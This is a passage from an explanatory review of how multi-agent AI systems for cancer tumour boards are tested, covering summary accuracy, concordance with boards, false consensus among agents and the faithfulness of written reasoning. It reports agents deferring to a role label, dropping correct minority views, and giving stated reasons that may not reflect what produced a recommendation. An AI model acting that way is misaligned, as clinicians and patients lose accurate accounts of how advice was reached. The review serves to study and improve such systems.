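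The bigger problem for a case like the invented one is that Blondeel and colleagues removed about a quarter of the facts from the test. Clinicians had mentioned these facts at the meetings, but they were missing from the exported records. Removing them makes the test a fair measure of how well the agent reads what it receives. But a mutation result that existed only in an unreadable scan would probably have been removed too, and the agent would have lost no points for leaving it out. Such an omission harms the patient whether or not the agent could read the result, so a hospital that runs TBFact on its own records (as Microsoft suggests it can) should put those facts back in.

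### The Mayo Clinic's test

The Mayo Clinic tried Microsoft's orchestrator on its own past cases of breast, brain, and liver and bile duct cancers. *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* reports 57 survey responses from five physicians, who rated the summaries from 0 to 4 on qualities such as completeness, clarity and how factual they seemed. The average rating was above 2.8 in every category. Each physician gave about 11 responses on average, so the survey provides much less evidence than 57 independent opinions would.

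Oncology fellows (doctors in specialist training) took 13.57 minutes less per patient to review a generated summary than to write one themselves. Some may already have known the cases, which would have sped up the review.

The 13-minute saving also calls for caution because some of it probably comes from fellows opening fewer documents. Writing a summary requires a fellow to go through the record, but a fellow reviewing one may not do so and could miss an unread scan. To test whether the saving is safe, researchers would have to plant omissions in the summaries and count how many the fellows found.

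The software used at most the 1,000 most recent notes for each patient, so it would miss the oldest notes in a longer record, which might include the original biopsy. Reviewers liked having citations but found that links were sometimes unreliable or did not lead to the primary source. This is a serious fault because the human check consists largely of following the citations. The paper concludes that its results do not establish that the system is clinically safe or ready for routine use, or that its summaries are at least as good as a manual review.

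### Stanford's test on 1,180 patients

The largest test of record summaries for tumour boards comes from Stanford. *VISTA Architect* (2026) describes software that builds a timeline from a patient's record once, links each event to its source, and uses the timeline to answer later questions. Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues used it to fill in 15 fields, such as histology, metastasis and allergies, for 1,180 patients with lung or other chest cancers. GPT-5 judged 96.4% of the 17,700 entries correct.

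Kiiskinen and colleagues included date of birth and sex among the 15 fields as controls, because an error in either would have exposed a fault in the pipeline. Neither had any errors. Accuracy across the other 13 fields was 95.85%. The date of the last CT scan had the lowest accuracy, at 92.1%. Genetic test results were correct for 95.4% of patients, so about 54 patients had a wrong entry in the field that often determines which lung cancer drug they get.

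Accuracy per entry is also higher than accuracy per patient. The records of the 1,180 patients contained 637 wrong entries. If the errors fell at random, about four in ten patients would have had at least one. The errors may well have clustered in the messiest records, in which case fewer patients were affected but some had several errors.

On a subset of 30 patients, a simpler system that used keyword search to pass matching pieces of the record to the same models got about 67% of entries right, against 96.9% for VISTA. It got 37% right for previous surgery, since old operations are often mentioned only in passing in a later note. Kiiskinen and colleagues call this a coarse comparison, and a well-tuned search system would presumably have come closer to VISTA.

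The VISTA paper also compares its system's 96.4% with the 84% for Microsoft's agent, but the two tests have little in common. VISTA filled in a fixed form, while Microsoft's agent had to decide which facts to record.

GPT-5 both wrote and judged the final patient information. Another model did the earlier extraction, and the judge worked from the raw record, but GPT-5 could still miss the same errors in both roles. A clinician therefore checked 480 of the judge's decisions for the 30 patients. The clinician agreed with 95.4% of them and was uncertain about the rest. The judge also caught all six of VISTA's errors in that sample, but with so few errors, a judge that caught only about 60% would still have a 5% chance of catching them all.

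Like Microsoft's test, this one could not have exposed the missing scan. The judge compared VISTA's entries with the exported Stanford record, which may lack notes and laboratory results from other hospitals. If the record had no result, "no documentation" counted as correct, so the software would have received full marks for reporting no EGFR result for the invented patient. That answer would accurately reflect the record, but the test did not measure how often a result missing from the record exists somewhere else.

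### Monitoring after launch

Stanford's thoracic tumour board already uses another tool in its meetings. Ellis-Caleo, Keyes and colleagues describe the tool's development in *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board*. Staff first used AI manually to prepare the summaries shown on screen to the board. The team then built several automated versions, scored them against physicians' summaries, put one into routine use and kept monitoring it.

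Kiiskinen and colleagues, who built on this work, report that its language-model judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. They also report its finding that, for a well-defined task like this, tightly constrained workflows could match or outperform designs that gave the agents more freedom. This second finding is relevant to the graded view of responsibility because it suggests that a hospital need not give agents more autonomy to get a better summary.

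Monitoring after launch matters because a test before launch covers only one version of the software and one set of patients. Vendors update models, clerks start filing documents differently, and a new clinic may send patients with unfamiliar records. Reports from other hospitals show that monitoring can easily end up only counting users.

At Duke, a record-search tool called Scout retrieves notes, laboratory results and pathology reports in several steps and cites its sources. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) lists training, incident reporting, workflow validation and ongoing monitoring among what a hospital must plan for when it moves from a pilot to general use. The study examined who used the tool and for what, and did not retest its accuracy or assess clinical outcomes. Adoption figures are useful for planning, but they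 do not show whether a tool is accurate, because one that omitted one EGFR result in 20 could still be widely used.

Surveys have a similar weakness. *The Daily Dose* (2026) evaluated a tool that emails radiation oncologists a daily summary of each patient on their schedule. After a month, doctors said in an anonymous survey that they felt better prepared, particularly when covering for a colleague, though they also reported occasional inaccuracies. Doctors covering for a colleague have the most to gain from a summary, but they are also the least likely to notice errors in it because they don't know the patient.

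At Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London, clinical staff and a language-model judge both scored AI-generated cancer summaries in live use. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes this work and considers situations in which the judge may be less accurate than the model it is grading. That possibility is a good reason to keep the human scores even after the automatic ones look reliable.

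Small samples make monitoring slow. If 5% of timelines omit an important result and a hospital checks 20 patients' timelines a month against their full records, it would find about one omission a month. If a model update doubled the error rate, the hospital would find about two, an increase it could mistake for chance. Running the old and new versions on the same few hundred records would show the difference much sooner, provided that the vendor announces the update in advance.

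### Tests of treatment recommendations

Fewer studies have tested whether several agents can choose a treatment. In *Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLMs in Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making for Challenging Cancer Cases*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used data from real meetings about difficult cases to compare single agents with several multi-agent designs. Agents that had specialist roles and communicated with one another came closest to the human team's decisions. The study measured agreement with the team, and the paper limits the finding to its own data.

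A larger study in Shanghai, *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used records of 2,174 patients with stomach, bowel or oesophageal cancer from two hospitals. The team trained its system on 1,500 cases, used 174 for validation and kept 500 for the final test. Separate agents handled the clinical notes, endoscopy images, radiology reports and laboratory results, and a core agent wrote the board's report. The team compared this system with a single model that had the same training but received all the patient information at once.

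Three senior oncologists scored a sample of the reports without knowing which system had produced them. The multi-agent system averaged 4.60 out of 5 and the single model 3.76. The paper doesn't give the sample size. Each of these figures is an unweighted average of seven scores, including structure and professional style, so a gain in style counts as much as a gain in medical accuracy. On accuracy alone, the multi-agent system still scored higher, 4.58 to 3.72.

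Some of the advantage may come from doing more work, since the single model had no intermediate step for extracting the facts. *TumorBoard* (2026), on a system for brain cancer, addresses this by giving every version the same total computing budget.

The Shanghai system's score fell to 4.35 when the component that looks for conflicts between agents was switched off. This component raises a warning if the endoscopy and radiology agents disagree about the stage by more than one level, and the system then recommends a pathology test. Without the agent that reads the clinical notes, the score fell to 3.65, slightly below that of the single model, which had the notes. Losing this source of information therefore lowered the score by more than the whole multi-agent design had raised it. This fits the invented case, where five agents could not make up for one unread file.

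Zhang and colleagues also report that clinicians saw notably fewer unsuitable treatments, such as drugs the patient should not have, but give no count. A hospital deciding whether to use the system would find that count more useful than the composite score.

*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, July 2026) is more informative about errors. It tested seven designs on the cases of 72 patients from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, 18 at each stage from I to IV. The simplest design was one model with no tools. In the most elaborate, an orchestrator could create its own subagents, and the draft went to a fact-checking agent.

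They scored the answers with rubrics, which list specific things that a good or bad answer would contain. A language model wrote the 1,147 rubric items after seeing the treating oncologist's real decisions, which the systems under test did not see. Each item is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is its net points divided by the highest possible total.

The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 with the most elaborate design, scored 0.594. Adding tools or agents improved some models' scores and lowered others'. Average scores were highest for stage I (0.545) and lowest for stage III (0.441), where doctors have more options to weigh and would benefit most from help. Newer models tended to do better, so these figures may soon be out of date.

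A score near 0.6 is also hard to interpret because it can come from a dangerous answer or from an incomplete but harmless one, which a doctor would much prefer. Suppose a case has three desirable items, worth 8, 8 and 4 points, and one harmful item worth −8. An answer that contains all four earns 12 points out of 20, or 0.60. An answer that leaves out one of the 8-point items and contains nothing harmful also scores 0.60.

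Almeida and colleagues seem to have recognised this problem, because they also had an oncologist check every claim in ten answers. The answers came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was among the best performers, using the same elaborate design. The oncologist found 75 errors:

| Error | Number in ten answers |
|---|---|
| Right recommendation, wrong justification | 17 |
| Wrong or imprecise recommendation | 15 |
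| Real source that does not support the claim | 12 |
| Missing recommendation | 12 |
| Overconfident statement | 8 |
| Incomplete justification | 5 |
| Outdated claim | 4 |
| Invented source | 2 |

The drafts for ten patients still had 27 wrong or missing recommendations after a fact-checking agent had reviewed them. The study doesn't classify these errors by potential harm, and some may have been minor. One oncologist made all the judgments, and a second might have disagreed with a few. Still, the result supports the conclusion that these systems are not ready for unsupervised use.

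The check took the oncologist an average of 1 hour and 35 minutes per patient. Few doctors could spend that long before signing, and Almeida and colleagues suggest that doctors might prefer to search trusted sources themselves.

The test also left out the hardest part of the work, which is assembling the facts from a patient's notes. Medical students supervised by a physician had already summarised the notes, and the study included only patients with enough information. The Shanghai study likewise used cases with complete information. Both sets of results therefore probably overstate how well the agents would do with a patient who has just transferred from another hospital with half her file in scanned documents.

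Two other tests are further from a tumour board's work. One is a study in *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics* in which several agents find the relevant guideline, extract the key information and answer a clinical question. *Tumour board–inspired AI system improves interpretation of oncology guidelines*, in Oncology News, describes it. The study tests whether the guideline agent interprets its guideline correctly, so it would not detect the error in the invented case, where the agent did so but applied the guideline to a patient who didn't exist.

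Microsoft's MAI-DxO, from 2025, uses a language model to play a panel of doctors who order tests and work towards a diagnosis. On 304 difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its best version diagnosed about 85% correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors could not consult colleagues, books or the internet, as they normally could in a hospital. Each case also had a known answer, unlike a choice between two reasonable cancer treatments.

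### Why matching the board is a weak measure of safety

The usual score for treatment recommendations is concordance, the share of cases in which the system's recommendation matches the board's. A review in *iScience*, *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* (2025), found that reported agreement between AI and boards commonly ranges from 70% to 90%. Neither a high score such as 90% nor a low one such as 60% means much without some idea of what else could have produced it.

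*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* reports that language models matched the tumour board in roughly 60% to 70% of liver, pancreatic and bile duct cancer cases. The board chose chemotherapy in 77 of its 107 decisions, so a program that always recommended chemotherapy would have matched the type of treatment in 72% of cases, slightly more than the models did.

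*Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* compared ChatGPT-4's radiotherapy decisions with the tumour board's for 101 patients. ChatGPT-4 matched the board in 76% of cases, and a specialist working independently matched it in about 90%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.61 for ChatGPT-4 and 0.72 for the specialist. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, which is what a program that always recommended chemotherapy would score. On this task, a system that matched the board 90% of the time would therefore be doing about as well as a competent specialist, and it would be a mistake to expect 100%.

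Measured agreement also depends on how detailed the comparison is. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested two small, locally run models with 17 patients at a working tumour board. One of the models matched the board on whether to aim for a cure in 94% of cases, but named the same first-choice treatment in only 35%.

A model can disagree with the board without being wrong. Two treatments may be equally good, and the board may have chosen one because the patient lives far from the radiotherapy unit, a reason missing from the case summary. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) uses recordings of actual meetings, which can preserve some of these reasons. In the head and neck study, the most valuable output identified something the board had missed, a follow-up examination that nobody had performed, and the board improved its recommendation. If the researchers had only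 counted matches with the board's original decision, the model would have received no credit for this and might even have scored lower.

Agreement does not always mean the recommendation is correct, either. Boards make mistakes, and treating clinicians depart from their recommendations fairly often. The problem is worse for AI because the board and the system may share the same bad information. In the invented case, the agents recommended durvalumab, and the board accepted it based on the agents' timeline. A researcher would record a perfect match. The more a board relies on the system for its facts, the less their agreement proves that the recommendation is right, so a hospital's concordance might rise after launch because the board is accepting the system's errors.

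Comparing a system with guidelines avoids some of this and can show how serious the differences are. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* found that ChatGPT fully matched German guidelines in 21 of 30 cases, with four minor deviations and five major ones. It fully matched them in all ten stage I cases but in only five of ten at stage II. A hospital whose board mostly sees complicated patients should therefore expect less agreement than the 70% average. Agreement with guidelines is also an imperfect measure, since a frail patient may need something other than the recommended treatment.

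An average can also obscure rare but dangerous errors. Two systems could each match the board in 180 of 200 cases, a concordance of 90%, even if one system's 20 disagreements were all reasonable alternatives and the other's included three drugs that could kill the patient.

Studies of this size would often miss rare but dangerous recommendations, for the same reason that 250 safe renewals would prove little in Utah. If none of 100 recommendations is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 120 patients a year at a centre of Stanford's size. The error analysis in the breast cancer study is therefore a better model for safety testing than the concordance studies, even though it covered only ten patients.

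In a better test, specialists from another hospital would see the human board's recommendation and the system's side by side, without labels, and judge whether each is acceptable, poor or dangerous. They should also have the original record, so that they could find facts that both the board and the system had missed. The test would also measure the board's own error rate, which hospitals don't usually know.

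### Nobody has shown that patients do better

None of these tumour-board studies measured whether the system helped patients live longer, suffer fewer complications or avoid a wrong treatment. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* had experts rate agreement between several models and a real board, and states that it did not measure the accuracy of treatment or patient outcomes. Kiiskinen and colleagues leave the effect on the quality of decisions to future studies.

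Some researchers have asked about potential harm, which is closer to what patients care about than whether two summaries contain the same facts. Okoone's *Agentic AI tools for hospital course summaries*, a technology company's blog post, describes a ten-week trial at Stanford of software that drafted daily summaries of hospital stays. Physicians reportedly judged that 88% of the unedited summaries posed no risk to patients. They flagged one for moderate harm but later cleared it as safe. The post is second-hand and rather enthusiastic, and the physicians were estimating what might happen if somebody relied on the text.

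Retrospective studies also provide little evidence of how the software's advice would affect patients, because nobody acted on it. In the brain cancer radiotherapy study, every patient received the treatment the board chose, so there is no way to know how patients would have fared under ChatGPT-4's recommendations in the 24% of cases where it disagreed.

The head and neck study is one of the few here to run alongside a working board, and it used two single models instead of a team of agents. The board made its decision first and saw the models' suggestions afterwards. This is a sensible way to begin, because a bad suggestion is less likely to sway doctors who have already decided. It also means the study can't show what happens when doctors start from a case that agents have prepared, which is how Microsoft's and Oxford's systems would work. Oxford's planned simulated meetings could test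 this without putting patients at risk.

A trial that measured outcomes would have to be large. If 5% of patients currently receive a seriously wrong recommendation and a system reduced this to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would equal more than three years of tumour board patients at a centre as big as Stanford. Measuring survival would take even longer, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model several times before the results came in.

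In the meantime, hospitals could count more modest measures: treatments that doctors reversed within three months because a missing result turned up, biomarkers nobody tested for before the first dose, and cases the board had to discuss again because the summary was wrong. These also happen without AI, so a hospital should start counting before it installs the agents.

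## Whether agreement among agents shows that a recommendation is right

Agreement among agents can be strong evidence that a recommendation is right, or almost none, depending on how often the agents make the same mistake in the same case. An oncologist has to decide whether to trust the agents' report years before outcome data are available, and she may be reassured that they all agreed.

### The arithmetic of a unanimous answer

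Suppose that three agents each choose between two treatments, and each picks the wrong one 20% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't make the others' mistakes more likely. All three are then right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases, and all three are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. They agree in 52% of cases, and their shared answer is wrong in about 1.5% of those (0.8 ÷ 52).

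Now suppose that in half of all cases the agents share one source of error, such as a summary that omits a test result. In that half they always give the same answer, which is wrong 20% of the time. In the other half their errors are independent, as before. The agents are then unanimous in 76% of all cases (50% plus half of 52%) and unanimously wrong in 10.4% (10% plus half of 0.8%). When they agree, they are therefore wrong about 14% of the time (10.4 ÷ 76).

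| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Shared source in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agents unanimous | 520 | 760 |
| Unanimous but wrong | 8 | 104 |
| Agents split two to one | 480 | 240 |
| Split, with the majority wrong | 96 | 48 |

Each agent has the same accuracy in both columns. Shared errors make a unanimous answer about nine times as likely to be wrong, and they also make unanimity more common, so the less trustworthy system looks more certain. Adding agents doesn't fix this. With five agents, the error rate of unanimous answers falls to 0.1% if errors are independent, but rises slightly, to 15%, if half the cases have a shared source. It rises because five independent agents seldom all agree, so a larger share of the unanimous answers comes from the cases with a shared source.

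The figure of one half is an assumption, and the real share will vary between systems. There are two reasons to expect it to be large. Agents built on the same model share its training data and tend to fail on the same questions. Agents that read the same extracted record also lack whatever information it omits, whichever company made their models. In the invented case, five different models would still have received a timeline with no EGFR result, although one of them might have requested it.

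Human specialists are useful to one another partly because they know different things. *OpenTumorBoard* describes a recorded meeting in which somebody proposed giving a patient more radiation to the area where his prostate had been. The radiation oncologist pointed out that the patient had already received 71.8 gray there, a substantial dose, and the board decided to monitor him instead. The same project asked single language models to play every specialist in a simulated meeting and reach a consensus. A model can easily write a discussion that ends in agreement, but all its specialists have the same knowledge. The best model scored 2.78 out of 5 for matching the real board's conclusions, as judged by another language model.

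### An audit of 14,400 runs

False consensus is agreement among agents that does not come from independently checking the evidence. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for its causes with a method they call MedAgentAudit. They posted the paper in October 2025 and have since revised it.

The study began with 3,600 logs from six multi-agent designs. In some designs, a lead agent summarises the others' opinions and sends the summary back for review. In another, the agents read one another's answers and then vote, and confident agents' votes count for more. A language model described the faults in 720 of the logs, and two clinical experts sorted its descriptions into ten types of failure. Two experts then checked 360 further logs and found no new types.

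For the main audit, the team ran all six designs on 600 questions, using four models per question, for a total of 14,400 runs. All agents in a run used the same model. A separate auditor, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, checked each run at fixed points for the ten failures without interfering.

| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Stating an observation that the case does not support | 16.63% |
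| Reading the case | Answering without using the required source, such as the image | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Assigning specialties that do not fit the question | 22.71% |
| Discussion | Giving a generic answer in a specialist role | 42.73% |
| Discussion | Repeating initial views without re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| Discussion | Leaving a conflict unresolved | 9.33% |
| Final answer | Following an agent because of its role (authority bias) | 28.76% |
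| Final answer | Changing the answer between rounds with no new facts | 18.53% |
| Final answer | Ignoring contradictions in the reasoning | 5.48% |
| Final answer | Suppressing a correct minority view | 5.11% |

The 98.42% figure overstates the problem because it counts every case in which the auditor flagged repetition even once. The rate per check is 86.89%. An agent that was right the first time also has no reason to change its answer. But an agent that restates its view without returning to the evidence adds nothing new, so a reviewer should not count a second round of agreement as a second opinion.

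Authority bias is harder to justify in software than in a hospital. In one run, two specialist agents kept answer A for a CT scan of the pelvis, but the final answer was B, the choice of the agent labelled "Radiology". A human radiologist has years of training that a surgeon lacks, whereas the agents in this study were copies of one model with different instructions, so the label was a poor reason to prefer one copy's answer.

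The auditor flagged authority bias in 35% of first attempts to combine the opinions and in 69% of third attempts. Suppression of a correct minority rose from about 4% in the first round to between 17% and 19% in later rounds. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents in later rounds treat earlier conclusions as if somebody had already checked them. Some of the rise probably occurs because the cases that reach a third round are harder than average, since several of the designs add a round only if the agents still disagree.

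Agents can agree on a wrong answer after one of them misreads the evidence, as happened with a question about a pathology picture. Before any discussion, one agent chose the correct option, A, but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp and described the scene as an operation. The agents built on that description in their discussion and unanimously chose B.

In another example, closer to a tumour board's work, three specialist agents chose the same option but relied on incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes. The lead agent dismissed the conflict as a difference in terminology. A clinician who saw only the vote would have counted three supporting opinions, although at most one of the staging rules could have been right.

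### How far to trust the auditor

Zhu and colleagues had three medical experts check 400 of their auditor's verdicts. For each type of failure, they picked 20 cases that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had cleared. By majority vote, the experts confirmed 76% of the 200 flags and 97% of the 200 clearances.

The paper also reports that the auditor catches 96.5% of real failures (its sensitivity). That figure depends on a sample in which half the verdicts were flags, but most of the ten types of failure are much rarer. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 checks for suppressed minority views and flags 50. At the rates above, 38 of the flags would be correct, but about 28 of the 950 clearances would be wrong. The auditor would have caught 38 of 66 real failures, or less than 60%. Six misses are too few for a precise estimate, but the published rates for rare failures could well be too low.

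The paper's rates for some common failures are probably too high. Its accuracy scores imply that the experts confirmed only 12 of the 20 flags for generic answers in a specialist role. If that held throughout the study, the true rate would be closer to 26% than 43%. The experts also disagreed fairly often, with a kappa of 0.63. Gemini 3 Flash was both the auditor and one of the four models audited, so it may have missed mistakes that it tends to make itself.

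The larger limitation is that all 600 questions were multiple-choice benchmark questions, based on licensing exams, research abstracts and medical images, some as simple as whether a picture contains a liver. None involved a live patient or a long hospital record, and the six designs had no search tools. The audit shows convincingly that these failures occur and how they spread, but a hospital should not expect the same percentages from its own agents. Agents that can look up a guideline may do better, while those that must assemble a history from scanned letters may do worse.

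### Teams that reduce harm

Other studies have found that several models can be safer than one. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 real requests for advice that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, so the benchmark could score both dangerous advice and dangerous omissions. In the 2026 revision, individual models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

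Wu and colleagues combined leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in three ways: a model reviewed its own answer, a different model reviewed it, or one model merged several independent answers. Teams did not always beat the best single model, and a badly chosen order could make the result worse. With the same final reviewer and the same number of agents, reviewing another company's model scored 2.6 percentage points higher than self-review, which is consistent with different models making partly different mistakes. But the choice of final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models, so a hospital that wants safer advice should first choose a strong model as the final reviewer.

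A follow-up study on eye disease, *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026), found a bigger effect. It tested three "councils" of four models each on 100 written cases. The members answered separately, then ranked one another's answers without knowing which model had written them, and a chair wrote the final answer. The council of top commercial models gave potentially harmful answers in 10.0% of cases, compared with an average of 22.5% for its members. For freely available models, the rate fell from 38.5% to 22.0%.

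The comparison with the average member overstates the benefit of the councils, since a hospital would rather use the best model. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers in 9% of cases, while its council gave them in 16%. A council is still useful to a hospital that doesn't know which model is best for its patients. A language model did all the scoring, and it agreed only moderately with a second model about which answers were harmful, but the councils did better than their average member with both judges.

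The type of harm also changed. Based on the published counts, the share of answers whose only harm was an omission fell from about 14% to 10%, while the share with any other kind of harm fell from 17% to 6%. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that a council keeps what its members agree on and drops points that only one of them raised. This would help when one model suggests a dangerous drug, but it would also discard a needed EGFR test if only one agent asked for it.

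*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether it matters that agents share a model. Three "doctor" agents with identical instructions discussed each case under a supervising agent. The doctor agents either all used the same model or used one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Across 498 cases of rare disease, the mixed team ranked the right diagnosis first in 39.3%, compared with 37.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and 36.6% for three copies of Gemini. The copies did particularly badly on one subset of 88 cases, where their discussion lost correct answers that Gemini could find on its own. Gemini alone included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 70% of those cases, but the three copies did so in only 59%.

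On 165 difficult cases from medical journals, however, the mixed team scored 36.4% and three copies of OpenAI's o4-mini scored 35.8%, a difference of one case. A single o4-mini scored 32.1%, so nearly all of the improvement there came from using three agents and a supervisor rather than from mixing models.

Mixed teams also lost some correct answers. In three of the four sets of cases, the best single model or single-company team was right and the mixed team wrong in 7% to 14% of cases. Yuan and colleagues call this the "consensus trap", in which a majority gradually gets the one agent with the right diagnosis to give it up. They recommend warning the user when agents disagree strongly. This would help when a majority overrides a correct minority, but no warning would appear in a case like the invented one, where all the agents agreed.

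### Making one agent object

Some committees appoint a devil's advocate to stop people from agreeing too quickly. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave this job to a "Catfish Agent". It looks for what they call silent agreement, when agents settle on an answer without discussing it, and challenges them gently if the discussion is shallow or forcefully if everyone has agreed at once. On the hardest questions, it can choose its own specialty and move between teams.

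With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the Catfish Agent raised accuracy on difficult exam questions from 36% to 50%. On questions of intermediate difficulty, silent agreement fell from 21 of 34 questions to 6 of 35. These samples are small, and the evidence that silent agreement causes errors is mixed. Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant link between the two. But in MedAgents, one of the older designs they tested, silent agreement preceded 64% of all answers to the exam questions and 62% of the wrong ones, so answers reached silently were no more likely to be wrong. In another design, MDAgents, silent agreement preceded 61% of all answers and 68% of the wrong ones.

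Objections can also mislead. In one of the paper's examples, the first team was leaning towards one of two kidney-protecting drugs for a woman with diabetes, kidney disease and high blood pressure. The Catfish Agent argued for amlodipine instead, to control her blood pressure, and the team switched to it. The system returned to the correct answer, one of the kidney drugs, only because another team reviewed the case after the objection. The gain in accuracy from 36% to 50% is a net figure, meaning that dissent corrected more answers than it spoiled.

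An objection is more useful if it must cite evidence. The brain cancer system in *TumorBoard* has a critic that challenges agents on a fixed list of problems, including outdated sources, missing prerequisites and false consensus. The challenged agent must produce new evidence, narrow its claim, lower its confidence or accept that a person should decide. In a test on 360 cases, unsupported consensus rose from 2.5% to 6.1% when the researchers removed the critic, and to 7.9% when they removed the ledger that ties each claim to its source.

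### Better teamwork or just more computing

Many of these results are also hard to interpret because several agents use more computing than one. Each eye-disease council made nine calls to a model per case (four answers, four reviews and a final synthesis), while the single models made one. A single model given nine calls could draft an answer, criticise it and try again, and it would probably improve too. Unless both sides use the same amount of computing, usually measured by tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), nobody can tell whether the agents' collaboration helped or only the extra computing did.

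*TumorBoard* helps to separate the two with a test that gave every version the same budget, model and sources. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the recommended actions matched those of experts.

| Version | Score | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering directly | 0.612 | 0.18 |
| One agent that plans and criticises its own work | 0.694 | 0.43 |
| Several agents in free discussion | 0.708 | 0.72 |
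| Several agents exchanging structured claims | 0.741 | 0.78 |
| Full system with a safety check | 0.772 | 0.84 |

Self-criticism by one agent improved the score by 0.082. Replacing that agent with a group that discussed freely raised it by only another 0.014 and cost two-thirds more. The rules for exchanging and checking claims helped more than the discussion did.

These results need some caution because the full system cost nearly five times as much as the direct answer, even though the versions had equal budgets. The paper also reports two scores, 0.741 and 0.776, for what appears to be the same system without its safety check. That gap is larger than the improvement the paper claims for the full system, so the exact ranking of the best versions is uncertain.

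Unequal computing budgets matter less when a team of agents loses to a single model, because the team had more computing. On the difficult exam questions in Wang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o scored 39% when it reasoned step by step and 41% when it revised its own answer. The MDAgents team, built on the same model, scored 36%, and the MedAgents team scored 43%. On a harder set of questions from another benchmark, step-by-step reasoning scored 35% and each team scored 8%. Zhu and colleagues also found that teams helped in some settings but often did worse than a strong single model. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor to show that its agents beat one good model with the same budget and the same records.

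### What a reviewer may infer from unanimity

If every agent recommends durvalumab, the oncologist can reasonably conclude that the recommendation did not come from one agent's random error, such as misreading a line in the guideline. But agents that received the same summary of the patient's history have not checked whether it is complete, so she should treat their agreement as roughly one opinion based on that summary.

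Unanimity is stronger evidence that a recommendation is right if the agents ran on different companies' models, read the original documents separately, and answered before seeing the others' answers. The report could state whether each condition was met. It could also show how the agents voted in the first round, since a unanimous final answer may have started as a two-to-one split in which the minority was right.

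Disagreement among agents helps doctors find wrong recommendations, but doctors can miss many others if they skip the cases where the agents agree. Suppose a hospital sent doctors only the cases in which the agents disagreed, as a system of tiered supervision might. In the example at the start of this section, the doctors would see 96 of the 104 wrong recommendations if the agents' errors were independent, but only 48 of 152 if half the cases had a shared source of error. The case for the graded view of responsibility therefore depends heavily on whether a hospital's agents share sources of error.

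A hospital can check fairly cheaply whether its agents' errors are independent by taking 50 past cases in which the agents were unanimous and asking outside specialists, working from the original records, whether each recommendation was right. The specialists should find about one wrong recommendation if the errors were independent, as in the example, and about seven if half the cases had a shared source of error.

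## Whether the agents' reasoning can be validated

A vendor that advertises validated reasoning could mean that every fact the agents state is in the patient's record, that each step from those facts to the recommendation is sound and agrees with the guideline, or that the reasons the agents give are the ones that produced the recommendation. A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

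In the invented case, the report's reasons for recommending durvalumab all matched the timeline, but the guideline agent had wrongly treated a missing EGFR result as negative. If the patient's record had also contained a previous doctor's note planning durvalumab, and the agent had chosen the drug because of that note, the reasons in the report would have looked just as good even though they played no part in the choice.

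Researchers call this last property faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. It matters to a hospital because an explanation that doesn't reflect how the system reached one recommendation is a poor guide to what the system will recommend for the next patient.

### A ledger of claims and evidence

The brain cancer system in *TumorBoard* has an unusually detailed way of tracing facts. Its agents do not chat freely. They write to a ledger, in which each entry is a single claim linked to its evidence. A recommendation goes through these steps:

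1. A timeline agent lists each event in the record with its date, the date on which somebody documented it, its source and its certainty. If a date is ambiguous, the agent stores a range. Other agents can add conclusions but cannot alter the source evidence.
2. Specialist agents enter their claims. An entry holds the claim and its type, the supporting documents, the period for which the claim is valid, a confidence level, any prerequisites, any conflicting claims and a proposed action. The radiology agent may not recommend treatment, and the guideline agent may not add facts about the patient.
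3. The software links the entries. A link can mean that a document supports a claim, that two claims conflict, that a newer document replaces an older one, or that a recommendation depends on a finding. The software rejects circular support, where a claim ends up as evidence for itself.
4. A critic challenges weak claims, and the specialists have to respond.
5. A component called the safety governor marks each recommendation as supported, qualified, deferred or blocked.
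6. A chair agent writes the final note. It must preserve disagreements and cannot override a block.

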